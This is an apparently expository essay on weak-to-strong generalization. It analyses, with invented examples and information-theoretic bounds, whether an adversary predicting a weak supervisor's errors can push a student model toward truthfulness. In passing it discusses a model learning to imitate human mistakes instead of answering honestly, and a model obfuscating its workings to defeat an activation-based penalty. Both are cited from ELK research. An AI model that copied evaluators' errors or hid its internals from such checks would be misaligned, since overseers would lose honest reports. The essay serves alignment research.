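# The conflict between fitting weak labels and being uninformative about their errors

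## Weak labels, students and adversaries that look for errors

Weak supervision means training a machine-learning model on labels from an unreliable source, such as hurried annotators, rules of thumb or a smaller model. Some of the labels are wrong, and the people training the model usually do not know which. In the context of AI safety, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) points out that people will be weak supervisors once models do work that nobody can check reliably, and gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code.

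A model trained on a weak supervisor's labels may also learn the supervisor's mistakes. One proposed remedy adds a second model, an adversary, which tries to predict from the first model where the supervisor went wrong. Training penalizes the first model when the adversary succeeds. The objection is that this penalty seems to conflict with fitting the labels, because a model that fits wrong labels well appears bound to carry information about which ones are wrong.

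The idea comes from work on getting AI models to report what they know, a problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out for the Alignment Research Center. The Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) described a family of proposals that penalise a model when a second model can predict human behaviour from the first model's internal activations. An adversary that predicts human errors is closely related to these proposals. *ELK prize results* also gave a counterexample to them, in which the model obfuscates its own workings.

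### The weak-to-strong setup

Burns and colleagues designed an experiment to study the problem without a superhuman model. They first fine-tune a small pretrained language model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. Its predictions on fresh examples are the weak labels. They then fine-tune a much larger model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone. Finally, they fine-tune the same large model on correct labels to measure the ceiling, which is how well it can do the task when trained without label errors.

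Their measure is the share of the performance gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes. If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has closed half the gap. Students in these experiments usually beat their supervisors, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) stresses that they therefore do more than imitate them.

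For yes-or-no questions, four letters are enough to describe what happens on each one:

- **Y**, the truth, is the correct label.
- **W**, the weak label, is the supervisor's answer.
- **E**, the error indicator, is 1 where W differs from Y and 0 elsewhere.
- **S**, the student output, is the answer of the strong model after training on weak labels.

Any two of Y, W and E determine the third. For example, if the weak label W is "yes" and the error indicator E is 1, the true label Y must be "no". Much of the later argument relies on this fact.

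The numbers throughout come from two invented examples. Each has 1,000 questions, 500 whose true answer is "yes" and 500 whose true answer is "no", and the supervisor gets 200 of the 1,000 wrong. In Example 1, the errors are split evenly between the two classes. In Example 2, the supervisor says "yes" far too often, so most of its errors are on questions whose true answer is "no".

| Truth (Y) | Weak label (W) | Error (E) | Example 1 | Example 2 |
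|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0 | 400 | 480 |
| yes | no | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| no | no | 0 | 400 | 320 |
| no | yes | 1 | 100 | 180 |

The supervisor is 80% accurate in both examples, but it gives 500 "yes" labels in Example 1 and 660 in Example 2, a difference that is visible from the weak labels alone. Accuracy alone is a poor description of a supervisor in other settings too. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a mathematical treatment of choosing among several weak supervisors, finds that a student may adopt only some of a supervisor's errors, so the best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another.

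### Telling the truth or repeating the supervisor

At one extreme is a hypothetical student that always outputs the weak label (S = W), the perfect imitator, and at the other is one that always outputs the truth (S = Y), the truthful student. The people running the training want the truthful student, but the perfect imitator gets a lower training loss because the loss compares the student's outputs with the weak labels.

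Misfit is the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the weak label. The perfect imitator has a misfit of zero. The truthful student has a misfit of 20% in both examples, because it contradicts the supervisor on exactly the 200 wrong labels. But a misfit of 20% does not by itself indicate truthfulness. A student that contradicted the supervisor on 200 *correct* labels and repeated all the wrong ones would have the same misfit and an accuracy of only 60%.

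The term "misfit" comes from *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024), which used it for the student's average squared error on the weak labels in tasks where the answer is a number. The paper linked misfit to how much the student improves on its supervisor, and *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the link to classification. Counting disagreements is cruder than either paper's measure, but it suits yes-or-no answers and makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

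In a 2021 post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Paul Christiano described two policies a model could learn from human-labelled answers to questions. It could learn what Christiano calls the intended policy, which is to answer honestly as best it can, or it could learn to imitate people by predicting how a human would answer. Imitation is one way of following what the post calls the instrumental policy, which is to do whatever earns a low loss. Christiano gives two reasons why training might favour imitation. If the labels contain predictable errors, a model that reproduces them gets a lower loss than an honest one. And if the model already has to predict people for some other task, it can reuse that machinery, whereas honest reporting may need new machinery to put the model's own knowledge into words.

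The first of these reasons depends on the errors being predictable. Suppose the supervisor had a one-in-five chance of mislabeling any question, whatever its content. Nothing in a new question would show whether its weak label was wrong, so a student would fit the labels best by giving the true answer, which would match the label four times in five. But if the supervisor often misreads double negatives, a student can learn that pattern and lower its loss by making the same mistakes. Errors that can be predicted from the input in this way are called systematic errors. Burns and colleagues expect weak models to make errors that depend on the input, and they consider these much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

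The table fixes how many errors there are and on which side they fall, but not whether a student could predict them. A large enough student can memorise the wrong labels on questions it trained on. On new questions, a student can imitate the weak labels perfectly only if the errors are systematic and it has learned their pattern.

### How an adversarial penalty works

Adversarial penalties are older than the weak-to-strong setup. *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, 2016) used them to try to keep the output of particle physics classifiers from depending on poorly known experimental conditions. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) used them to try to keep predictions, such as a person's income bracket, from revealing the person's gender.

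The basic form has two models. A predictor maps an input to an answer, and its loss L_fit is low when the answers match the labels. An adversary takes the predictor's output and predicts some hidden variable from it, such as gender. Its loss L_adv is low when it predicts well. The adversary's training minimises L_adv. The predictor's training minimises

L_fit − λ · L_adv

where λ, the penalty weight, is zero or more. The minus sign does the work: the predictor's total falls when the adversary does badly. Training alternates between the two models, holding one fixed while updating the other, so that the adversary keeps adjusting to the latest version of the predictor. With λ at zero this is ordinary training. A large λ favours outputs from which the adversary can recover nothing, at whatever cost in fit.

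A toy example from Zhang and colleagues shows how the penalty changes a model. The predictor receives a group marker r, which is 0 or 1, and a noisy measurement u that averages one point higher in group 1. Ordinary training yields a score close to 0.7u + 0.7r, so being in group 1 raises a person's score through both the marker and the measurement. Deleting the marker would not help much, since u still carries some of the same information. Training against an adversary that predicts the group from the output changes the score to roughly 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r cancels group 1's higher average u, so the adversary can no longer tell the group from the output.

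Researchers still use this method. *FairITR* (2026), on rules for assigning medical and other treatments to individuals, uses the same weighted adversary and alternating updates. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (Sanford, Ayers and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the present subject because it applies the adversary to a model's own errors. Its models estimate forest cover from satellite images. If the estimates are too high far from roads and too low near them, a study that uses them to measure how roads affect forests will be wrong, so the adversary tries to predict nearness to a road from the model's errors. Sanford and colleagues warn that the bias remains if the adversary's weight is too low, and that the model may produce useless estimates if the weight is too high, since even a coin flip would satisfy the adversary.

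To apply the recipe to weak labels, one uses the student as the predictor, measures L_fit against W because there is no full set of correct labels, and makes E the hidden variable. The adversary then tries to predict the supervisor's errors. Training it is usually harder than in the fairness setting, because data sets often record gender but don't record which of the supervisor's labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore describe weak-to-strong learning as a particularly difficult debiasing problem in which the bias is unknown. Somebody has to establish the correct answers for at least a sample of questions before the adversary can be trained.

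### The claimed conflict

The loss on weak labels is lowest for a student that repeats all of them, including the 200 wrong ones. Anyone who knows the correct answers can compare them with that student's answers and find every mistake the supervisor made. The student therefore carries full information about the errors, which increases its penalty, and it can avoid the penalty only by departing from the labels. If this is right, no student can both fit the labels well and reveal little about their errors, and raising λ only trades a worse fit for less information about errors.

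Louppe and colleagues observed a similar conflict: a predictor cannot be both optimal and independent of a hidden variable that shapes the boundary between the classes. Weak labels seem to be such a case, since changing E from 0 to 1 on a question flips the label. But the argument above assumes that the person checking for errors *knows the correct answers*. Measuring the information in units shows how much the argument depends on this assumption.

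### Information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a foregone conclusion has 0. For something that happens with probability p, the formula is p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p)). In both examples the supervisor errs on 20% of questions, so

H(E) = 0.2 · log₂(5) + 0.8 · log₂(1.25) ≈ 0.722 bits.

That is the uncertainty, per question, of someone who knows the supervisor's error rate and nothing else.

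Mutual information is the amount by which an observation lowers that uncertainty. Edward Witten's *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018) puts it in terms of a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob: take the information content of Alice's message, subtract what Bob still lacks after hearing the signal, and the difference is what Bob has gained. Take Example 2 and let the signal be the weak label. Of the 660 weak "yes" labels 180 are wrong, about 27%, which leaves 0.845 bits of uncertainty about E. Of the 340 weak "no" labels only 20 are wrong, about 6%, which leaves 0.323 bits. The average over all 1,000 questions is 0.66 · 0.845 + 0.34 · 0.323 ≈ 0.668 bits, and so

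I(E; W) = 0.722 − 0.668 ≈ 0.054 bits.

The weak label is slightly informative about the errors, because a "yes" from this supervisor is more likely to be wrong than a "no". In Example 1, where 100 of the 500 "yes" labels and 100 of the 500 "no" labels are wrong, the same sum is exactly zero.

Conditional mutual information is the same subtraction for someone who already knows a third thing. *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) defines it as the expected amount one learns about X from Y when one already knows Z. Take Example 1 again, and suppose the observer knows the truth. The truth alone is no help, because the error rate is 20% among true "yes" and true "no" questions alike, so 0.722 bits of uncertainty remain. Adding the weak label settles the matter completely, because Y and W together fix E:

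I(E; W | Y) = 0.722 − 0 = 0.722 bits.

A student that imitates the weak labels perfectly outputs W, so both results also apply to it. In Example 1, an observer who has only the student's answers learns nothing about the errors, but one who also has the truth can identify every error.

Leakage is the number of bits that the student's output S adds to what an adversary can know about the error indicator E. If A is everything else the adversary has, leakage is I(E; S | A), which reduces to I(E; S) when A is empty. A student that gives the same answer to every question leaks nothing, whatever A is, and no student can leak more than the adversary's uncertainty about E before seeing S.

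The penalty can now be written in the same unit. Louppe and colleagues show that if the adversary's loss is the usual logarithmic one, the best possible adversary brings it down to the entropy that remains once the output is known, which here is H(E | S). By the definition of mutual information, H(E | S) = H(E) − I(E; S). Substituting this into L_fit − λ · L_adv gives

L_fit + λ · I(E; S) − λ · H(E).

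The last term depends only on the supervisor, so the student cannot change it. Training against an ideal adversary therefore minimises the loss on weak labels plus λ times the leakage, and the same derivation holds when conditioning on A. An adversary that falls short of the ideal has a higher loss, so the penalty is less than λ times the leakage. In Example 1 with λ = 1, the perfect imitator's penalty is zero when the adversary receives only the imitator's answers, and 0.722 bits per question when the adversary also receives the truth.

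## Four meanings of "uninformative about errors"

The perfect imitator in Example 1 leaks 0.722 bits to an adversary who has the truth as well as the answers, and nothing to one who has only the answers. So "uninformative about errors" is not fully defined until we specify what else the adversary has. There are four natural choices, and they differ in which student they penalize.

### What each adversary receives

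S ⊥ E means that S and E are independent, so learning one does not change the odds of the other. S ⊥ E | Y means that they are independent among questions with the same true answer. Leakage is zero exactly when the matching condition holds.

- **The output-only adversary** receives S. The requirement is S ⊥ E: the student says "yes" equally often on questions the supervisor got right and on questions it got wrong.
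- **The truth-informed adversary** receives S and Y. The requirement is S ⊥ E | Y: among questions whose true answer is "yes", the student is right equally often whether or not the supervisor was, and likewise for "no".
- **The label-informed adversary** receives S and W. The requirement is S ⊥ E | W: among questions with the weak label "yes", the student contradicts wrong labels no more often than right ones, and likewise for "no".
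- **The input-informed adversary** receives S and the question itself, X. The requirement is S ⊥ E | X.

Giving an adversary both the true label and the weak label is pointless, because the two together determine E.

Zhang and colleagues also define their adversaries by their input, which is either the predictor's output alone or the output together with the true label. They prove that the matching independence condition holds if the best possible adversary does no better with the output than without it. Replacing E with a demographic group turns the first two conditions into the fairness criteria that *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) calls independence and separation.

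### Leakage for the two students

Take the truthful student in Example 2, facing the output-only adversary. This student outputs Y, so its leakage is I(E; Y). Of the 500 questions whose true answer is "yes", the supervisor gets 20 wrong, or 4%, which leaves 0.2423 bits of uncertainty about E. Of the 500 whose true answer is "no", it gets 180 wrong, or 36%, which leaves 0.9427 bits. The two groups are the same size, so

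H(E | Y) = 0.5 · 0.2423 + 0.5 · 0.9427 = 0.5925 bits

I(E; Y) = 0.7219 − 0.5925 = 0.1294 bits.

The same subtraction gives the rest of the table. All figures are in bits per question.

| Adversary | Example 1: imitator | Example 1: truthful | Example 2: imitator | Example 2: truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-only | 0 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.129 |
| Truth-informed | 0.722 | 0 | 0.592 | 0 |
| Label-informed | 0 | 0.722 | 0 | 0.668 |
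| Input-informed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The large entries all arise because the adversary ends up with both Y and W, and so with E. An adversary that has the truth gets the weak label from the imitator, and one that has the weak label gets the truth from the truthful student. Example 2 has slightly smaller numbers because the truth or the weak label alone removes some of the uncertainty before the student answers.

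The bottom row assumes that each student's answer depends only on the question. For the imitator this means that the supervisor's errors are systematic.

### With the output alone, truth can cost more than imitation

In Example 1, the output-only adversary can't learn anything about the supervisor's errors from either student's answers. The supervisor's mistakes are split evenly between "yes" and "no", so it is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer a student gives. A penalty based on this adversary is therefore the same for both students, and the imitator still has the lower loss on the weak labels.

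Example 2 is worse, because the truthful student leaks more than twice as much as the imitator, 0.129 bits against 0.054. On the 800 questions the supervisor got right, both students answer "yes" 60% of the time. On the 200 it got wrong, the imitator answers "yes" 90% of the time and the truthful student 10%. The truthful student's rate of "yes" answers changes more between the two groups, so its answers reveal more about which group a question belongs to.

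A short derivation shows when this happens. Anyone who has E can turn Y into W and back again, so the pair (Y, E) has the same entropy as the pair (W, E):

H(Y) + H(E | Y) = H(W) + H(E | W).

Rearranging gives

I(E; Y) − I(E; W) = H(Y) − H(W).

The left side is the truthful student's leakage minus the imitator's. The right side is the entropy of the true answers minus the entropy of the weak labels, where entropy measures how evenly they divide between "yes" and "no". So the truthful student leaks more to the output-only adversary exactly when the true answers are more evenly divided than the weak labels. In Example 2, the true answers split 500 to 500, with an entropy of 1 bit, and the weak labels split 660 to 340, with an entropy of 0.925 bits. The difference of 0.075 bits equals the truthful student's leakage of 0.129 bits minus the imitator's 0.054 bits.

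When the true labels are split evenly between two classes, any imbalance in the supervisor's labels, in either direction, makes the truthful student leak more than the imitator. The imitator also has the lower loss on weak labels, so no value of λ gives the truthful student the lower total loss with such a supervisor.

Supervisors that make one kind of error more often than the other are easy to find among language models that grade other models' work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such graders, reports one that produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, roughly 60–65% of the three best judges' errors were wrong answers that they accepted.

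Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case in *Beyond Consensus*, where 14 models judged feedback on faulty Python programs written by high-school students. The judges typically approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Suppose the weak supervisor is a judge that approves exactly 96% of valid feedback and rejects exactly 25% of invalid feedback, and that 7.5% of the feedback is invalid, about the share in their data. The truthful student then leaks 0.162 bits to the output-only adversary, and the imitator leaks 0.088 bits.

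The lean can also be toward rejecting valid solutions. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed its task. For every model, the programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. They accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions, depending on the model. On an even mix of valid and invalid solutions, this lean would also make the truthful student leak more.

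The imitator leaks more when the supervisor favours the rarer answer. One grader in *Checking the Checkers* accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. If nine in ten responses were correct, it would approve about 55% of all responses, so its labels would be far more evenly split than the true ones. The output-only penalty would then penalise mainly the imitator. The direction of this penalty therefore depends on which answer the supervisor favours and on the mix of questions, and has no fixed connection with honesty.

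### With the weak label, every disagreement counts against the student

Giving the adversary the weak label W makes the result more consistent, but it favors the wrong student. The imitator always repeats W, so its output gives the adversary no further information about the errors. The truthful student disagrees with W on exactly the 200 wrong labels, so the adversary can identify every error by comparing the two.

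People who clean data sets look for this signal. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compared language models' labels with those of crowd workers and used the disagreements to look for label errors. The more confident the models were in their answers, the more likely a disagreement was to indicate a label error. A penalty based on the label-informed adversary would train the student to stop producing this signal.

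In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often image classifiers disagreed with their training labels as they learned the wrong ones. They trained the classifiers on photographs with human labels, and in one sample of 5,000 training images 39.4% of the labels were wrong. After two passes through the training data, a classifier disagreed with 39.5% of the labels in the sample, and after forty passes it disagreed with 0.6%. It had moved from something like the truthful student to something like the imitator. Comparing its predictions with the labels had become almost useless for finding errors, even though the classifier had improved by the label-informed standard.

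The signal is weaker on labels a model has not trained on, but the pattern is similar. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed a collection of scanned documents and judged 11.8% of the test labels wrong or doubtful. They then applied an automatic method for finding label errors to the predicted probabilities of each of eleven trained models. It found between 10.5% and 22.8% of the bad labels, depending on the model. It found the fewest with LayoutLMv3, which had the highest accuracy on the original test labels.

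Flagging every disagreement found more of the bad labels (23.5% to 38.4% of them), but only 38.3% to 53.3% of the flagged pages had a bad label. Real students make mistakes, so disagreement is weaker evidence of a bad label than it is with the truthful student. A well-trained adversary would learn how much weight to give it.

What would a student have to do to leak nothing here? It may contradict the supervisor, but only at a rate unrelated to whether the label is right. Suppose a student in Example 1 contradicts the supervisor on a random 20% of questions. Its misfit is 20%, the same as the truthful student's, and its leakage is zero. It is right when it agrees with a correct label or contradicts a wrong one, so its accuracy is

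0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 68%,

which is below the supervisor's 80%.

This drop in accuracy is general. Take all the questions with a given weak label, and let r be the share on which that label is right. If the student contradicts the same share d of the right labels and of the wrong ones, its accuracy in that group is r(1 − d) + (1 − r)d. When r is at least one half, this can't exceed r. So a student that leaks nothing to the label-informed adversary can't be more accurate than its supervisor, as long as at least half the "yes" labels and at least half the "no" labels are correct. Strictly enforcing the requirement rules out the improvement that weak-to-strong training is meant to produce.

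The exception does occur. For a judge at the limits taken from Jain and colleagues, about two thirds of the "invalid" verdicts would be wrong, because valid feedback is much more common. A student could beat that judge without leaking anything by answering "valid" every time, though this would reflect the judge's weakness more than the student's skill.

### With the whole question, the output adds nothing

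It may seem natural to give the adversary the question too, since systematic errors are by definition predictable from it. But a trained student is ordinarily a fixed function of the question. An adversary of unlimited power that has X and has learned this function can work out S for itself, so

I(E; S | X) = 0

for the imitator, the truthful student and every student in between. A student that answers partly at random also leaks nothing, provided its random choices have no connection with the errors. The exception is a student that receives extra information when it answers, such as the weak label itself.

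An input-informed adversary may still predict errors well without using the student's output. If the supervisor often misreads double negatives, for example, the adversary can simply look for them in the question. Its success would then be no evidence against the student, and the penalty could not influence the student, because no change in S would affect the adversary's loss. Anyone using such an adversary should compare its loss with and without the student's output, since its raw accuracy combines information from the student with information from the question.

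In practice, the output can still help an adversary that is too weak to work out a strong student's answer from the question alone. But the penalty then depends on the adversary's limits as well as the student's behaviour.

### Only the truth-informed adversary tells the students apart the right way

An adversary that is given the true labels extracts 0.722 bits about the weak labels' errors from the imitator in Example 1 and 0.592 bits in Example 2, but none from the truthful student in either. Raising λ therefore increases the imitator's total loss and doesn't change the truthful student's, so a large enough λ can reverse the preference created by the loss on weak labels. None of the other three adversaries has this effect in both examples. This meaning of "uninformative" is also the one under which the claimed conflict is real, and a lower bound on leakage for a given misfit makes the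 conflict precise.

When the adversary is given the truth, predicting the supervisor's error is the same task as predicting the supervisor's label, because Y and E together determine W. The truth-informed adversary therefore tests whether the student's answer reveals anything about the supervisor beyond what the truth already implies, which a truthful student's answer does not.

Students between the two extremes show how the truth-informed and label-informed penalties conflict. Suppose a student in Example 1 answers correctly wherever the supervisor does and corrects some of the supervisor's 200 mistakes, with half of its corrections on each side.

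| Mistakes corrected | Leakage, truth-informed (bits) | Leakage, label-informed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.722 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.448 | 0.124 |
| 100 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 150 | 0.124 | 0.448 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.722 |

Each further correction lowers one penalty and raises the other. The output-only adversary finds nothing in any of these students.

Real students are somewhere in between. Burns and colleagues measured how often the student agrees with the supervisor and split the result by whether the supervisor was right. A truthful student would agree with an 80% accurate supervisor 80% of the time. With ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which indicates that the students had copied some of the mistakes. When they added a training term that encourages the student to answer confidently even when it disagrees with the supervisor, agreement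 fell, mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. A student that changes in this way moves down the table, towards less leakage if the adversary has the truth and more if the adversary has the weak label.

The truth-informed adversary needs no more labelled data than the other three. Training any of the four requires knowing E for a sample of questions, and we can work out Y from E and the weak labels we already have for that sample. One can feed Y to a single adversary along with the student's output. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) instead uses two adversaries, one for each value of the true label. Here, that would mean one for questions whose answer is "yes" and one for questions whose answer is "no".

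Zero leakage to this adversary is still a weak guarantee of honesty. A student that always answers "yes" meets the condition, and so does one that always gives the wrong answer, because Y determines S in both cases. A student that makes many mistakes also meets it if those mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's. The penalty only discourages dependence on the supervisor's errors, so the incentive to be accurate has to come from the loss on weak labels.

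### Penalties on outputs and penalties on activations

All the figures so far are for a student that outputs only "yes" or "no", but in practice an adversary usually receives more information. Zhang and colleagues give theirs the predictor's output layer, for example a probability, because the training signal cannot pass back through a discrete answer. If a student outputs "yes" with 99% confidence where the supervisor is right and 90% confidence where the supervisor is wrong, an adversary can detect the errors from the probabilities but not from the answers alone.

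One can also attach the adversary further inside the student, to its activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. Call these Z. The student computes S from Z, so Z carries at least as much information about the errors:

I(E; Z | A) ≥ I(E; S | A),

where A is again whatever else the adversary has. A penalty on activations is therefore at least as strict as a penalty on outputs, and it can be much stricter.

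Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on a set of human labels, about 40% of which were wrong. After forty passes through the data, it had learned almost all the mistakes.

- **The prediction.** Flagging images where the prediction differed from the label found 1% of the wrong labels.
- **The probability.** The loss on each image, which depends on the probability given to its label, ranked a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a right one about 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
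- **The inside of the network.** Li and colleagues calculated how training on each image would change the network's weights, a quantity that combines the image's activations with an error signal set by its label. The pattern of these changes ranked the wrong label as more suspicious about 96% of the time. The rule they built on it found 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of the labels it flagged were indeed wrong.

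Li and colleagues explain this by noting that a picture of a cat labelled "dog" still produces the activations of a cat. Their audit uses the given labels but not the true ones, so it resembles the label-informed adversary with access to the network's interior. The perfect imitator's zero in that adversary's row of the leakage table applies only to the imitator's answers. The audit's accuracy also depends on which layers it uses. Across eleven sets of noisy labels, it ranked wrong labels correctly about 96% of the time using the last four blocks of the network, but only about 65% using just the final features and output probabilities.

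An adversary that can see activations may not need to be given the true answer. If the student internally represents both the true answer, Y, and the answer the supervisor would give, W, an adversary with access to Z has both and can therefore work out E. Its leakage is then the full 0.722 bits in both examples, whichever answer the student finally gives. *Trust Functions* (2026), on deciding which weak labels to trust, cites evidence that a model's internal representations can reflect correctness even when its final output is wrong.

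Giving this adversary the truth, Y, does not restore the separation between honest and imitating students. A student that represents both answers still reveals W through its activations, leaking 0.722 bits in Example 1 or 0.592 in Example 2, even if it always outputs the truth. The activation penalty applies to representing what the supervisor would say, whether or not the student outputs it. If an honest student has to predict people for some other purpose, it would have to hide or lose that information to escape the penalty.

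One argument for the stricter test comes from Zhao and colleagues, who prove that if a representation has the same distribution in two groups among examples with the same true label, every classifier built on it meets the corresponding condition on outputs. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) shows that the best adversary's performance on a representation limits how badly any such classifier can violate the condition. For weak labels, this means that a student whose activations pass the truth-informed test could not start copying the supervisor's errors just because someone retrained its final layer on those activations. A penalty on the output does not guarantee this, because the layer below may still contain information about the errors.

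Some proposals submitted to the Alignment Research Center penalise a model whose activations help to predict human behaviour. The Center noted that such proposals need a definition of predicting human behaviour that distinguishes it from reporting well. In Example 1, the truthful student's answer matches the weak label four times in five, so it provides 0.278 bits about W simply by being right. An adversary that predicts the supervisor's answers without allowing for what the truth already explains would therefore penalise a student for agreeing with a supervisor who is usually correct.

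## The argument that a good fit must encode the errors

Against an adversary that has the correct answers, the perfect imitator gives away all of the supervisor's errors and the truthful student gives away none. The objection to the penalty is a claim about every student in between: the better a student fits the weak labels, the more it must reveal about which of them are wrong. Step by step, the argument runs:

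1. Training on weak labels produces a student that fits them well, so its misfit is low.
2. Some of the weak labels are wrong (20% in both examples).
3. A student with a misfit well below 20% must repeat many of the wrong labels.
4. A student that repeats wrong labels encodes which labels are wrong.
5. The penalty grows with the amount of information the student encodes.
6. A better fit therefore brings a larger penalty.

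Counting alone shows that a student with a low misfit repeats some of the supervisor's errors. With a misfit of 5%, the student contradicts the supervisor on 50 of the 1,000 questions. Even if all 50 contradictions fall on wrong labels, the student still repeats the other 150 errors.

Some students repeat errors without encoding them. A student that answers "yes" to everything repeats 100 of the 200 errors in Example 1 and reveals nothing about them, but its misfit is 50%. A student that fits the labels well must encode their errors, which follows from the definitions of entropy and mutual information.

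### Why a close fit forces leakage

Take the truth-informed adversary, so that leakage is I(S; E | Y). Given Y, the weak label and the error indicator determine each other, so

I(S; E | Y) = I(S; W | Y).

Now measure fit in bits too, as I(S; W), the information the student's answer gives about the weak label. Giving an observer Y as well as S cannot reduce what the observer knows about W, so

I(S; W) ≤ I(S, Y; W) = I(Y; W) + I(S; W | Y) = I(Y; W) + I(S; E | Y).

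The first equality splits the pair's information about the weak label into the information from Y and the information S adds to it. In Example 1, the truth gives 0.278 bits about the weak label. Each bit of fit beyond that requires at least one bit of leakage. The perfect imitator has the maximum fit of 1 bit, so it must leak at least 0.722 bits, and it leaks exactly that much.

A bound in terms of misfit is easier to use, because misfit is a simple count of disagreements. Call the misfit m, and write h(p) for the entropy of an event with probability p. Someone who has the student's answer can work out the weak label by learning one more thing, whether the two agree, and the entropy of that is h(m). So H(W | S, Y) is at most h(m). Since H(W | Y) equals H(E | Y),

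I(S; E | Y) = H(W | Y) − H(W | S, Y) ≥ H(E | Y) − h(m).

In Example 1, H(E | Y) is 0.722 bits. A misfit of 5% gives h(m) = 0.286 bits, so the student must leak at least 0.436 bits per question. The table gives the bound at other levels of misfit. For comparison, the middle column repeats the leakage of the student that only corrects mistakes.

| Misfit | Lower bound, Example 1 | Student that only corrects mistakes, Example 1 | Lower bound, Example 2 |
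|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.592 |
| 5% | 0.436 | 0.448 | 0.306 |
| 10% | 0.253 | 0.269 | 0.123 |
| 15% | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Example 1, a student can reach the bound exactly. At 5% misfit, it would correct about 42 wrong labels and contradict about 8 right ones, chosen at random.

The bound is looser in Example 2. It reaches zero at a misfit of about 14%, but a student that leaks nothing has a misfit of at least 20%. Among questions with the same true answer, that student's answers are unrelated to the weak labels, so the best it can do is always give the more common label. It then misses 4% of the labels on true "yes" questions and 36% on true "no" questions.

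Students usually output probabilities, and the usual training loss is cross-entropy: the average of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the student gave to the weak label. This loss can't be lower than the uncertainty about W that remains once the student's output is known, so it is at least H(W | S, Y). Substituting it for h(m) gives

loss on weak labels + leakage ≥ H(E | Y).

In Example 1, the two add up to at least 0.722 bits per question for every student, whatever its design or training method. The balance between them depends on the penalty weight λ.

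### Who can read the errors

The proof conditions on the correct answers, Y, throughout. The conclusion fails without Y, since the imitator in Example 1 has a misfit of zero and leaks nothing to the output-only adversary. So "encode" in this argument refers to what a reader who has the correct answers could find out.

That reader's choice of questions also matters, because "fits the labels well" can mean that the student matches the labels it trained on or that it matches the labels the supervisor would give to new questions.

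### Noise stored in the weights

Suppose the errors are random, so that every weak label is equally likely to be wrong whatever the question says. A student can still match these labels on its training questions, but only by storing information about individual labels.

Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, measured this storage. Their quantity is I(θ; W | X), where θ stands for the network's weights and W and X for all the training labels and inputs together. It is the amount that someone who has the inputs would learn about the labels by also obtaining the weights. (The input-informed adversary found zero leakage because it had already learned the student's function. Here the function is the thing being revealed.)

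They begin with a way of splitting the cross-entropy loss that they take from earlier work by Achille and Soatto:

expected training loss = H(W | X) − I(θ; W | X) + mismatch.

H(W | X) is the uncertainty that remains in the labels once the inputs are known, and it depends only on the data. The mismatch is never negative and measures how far the network's probabilities are from the best ones its weights would support. The middle term has a minus sign, so training can lower the loss by storing label noise.

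Their theorem limits how well a network can fit the labels without such storage. Let r be the expected misfit on the training set, k the number of possible labels and i the stored bits per example. When the examples are independent draws from the same source,

h(r) + r · log₂(k − 1) ≥ H(W | X) − i,

where H(W | X) is now also per example. Harutyunyan and colleagues apply this to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after changing each label with 80% probability to a random wrong digit. A network that stores nothing about the noise must disagree with at least 80% of its training labels. If it stores one bit per example, the minimum falls to 40.5%.

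With two labels, log₂(k − 1) is zero, so the theorem becomes i ≥ H(W | X) − h(r). This has the same form as the bound on leakage, with stored bits in place of leaked bits and the question in place of the truth. If the errors in Example 1 were pure chance, a student with 5% misfit on its 1,000 training questions would have to store at least 436 bits about the labels.

For a modern network, 436 bits is very little. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate that GPT-family models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, 436 bits would take up about 120 parameters, and the errors in a million labels with the same error rate would take up about 120,000. The largest model they trained had 1.5 billion parameters, so capacity alone won't stop a large student from memorising its supervisor's errors.

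Harutyunyan and colleagues also tried to prevent the storage. They trained a second network to predict, without seeing the labels, the classifier's gradients, which are the corrections that training applies to the classifier.

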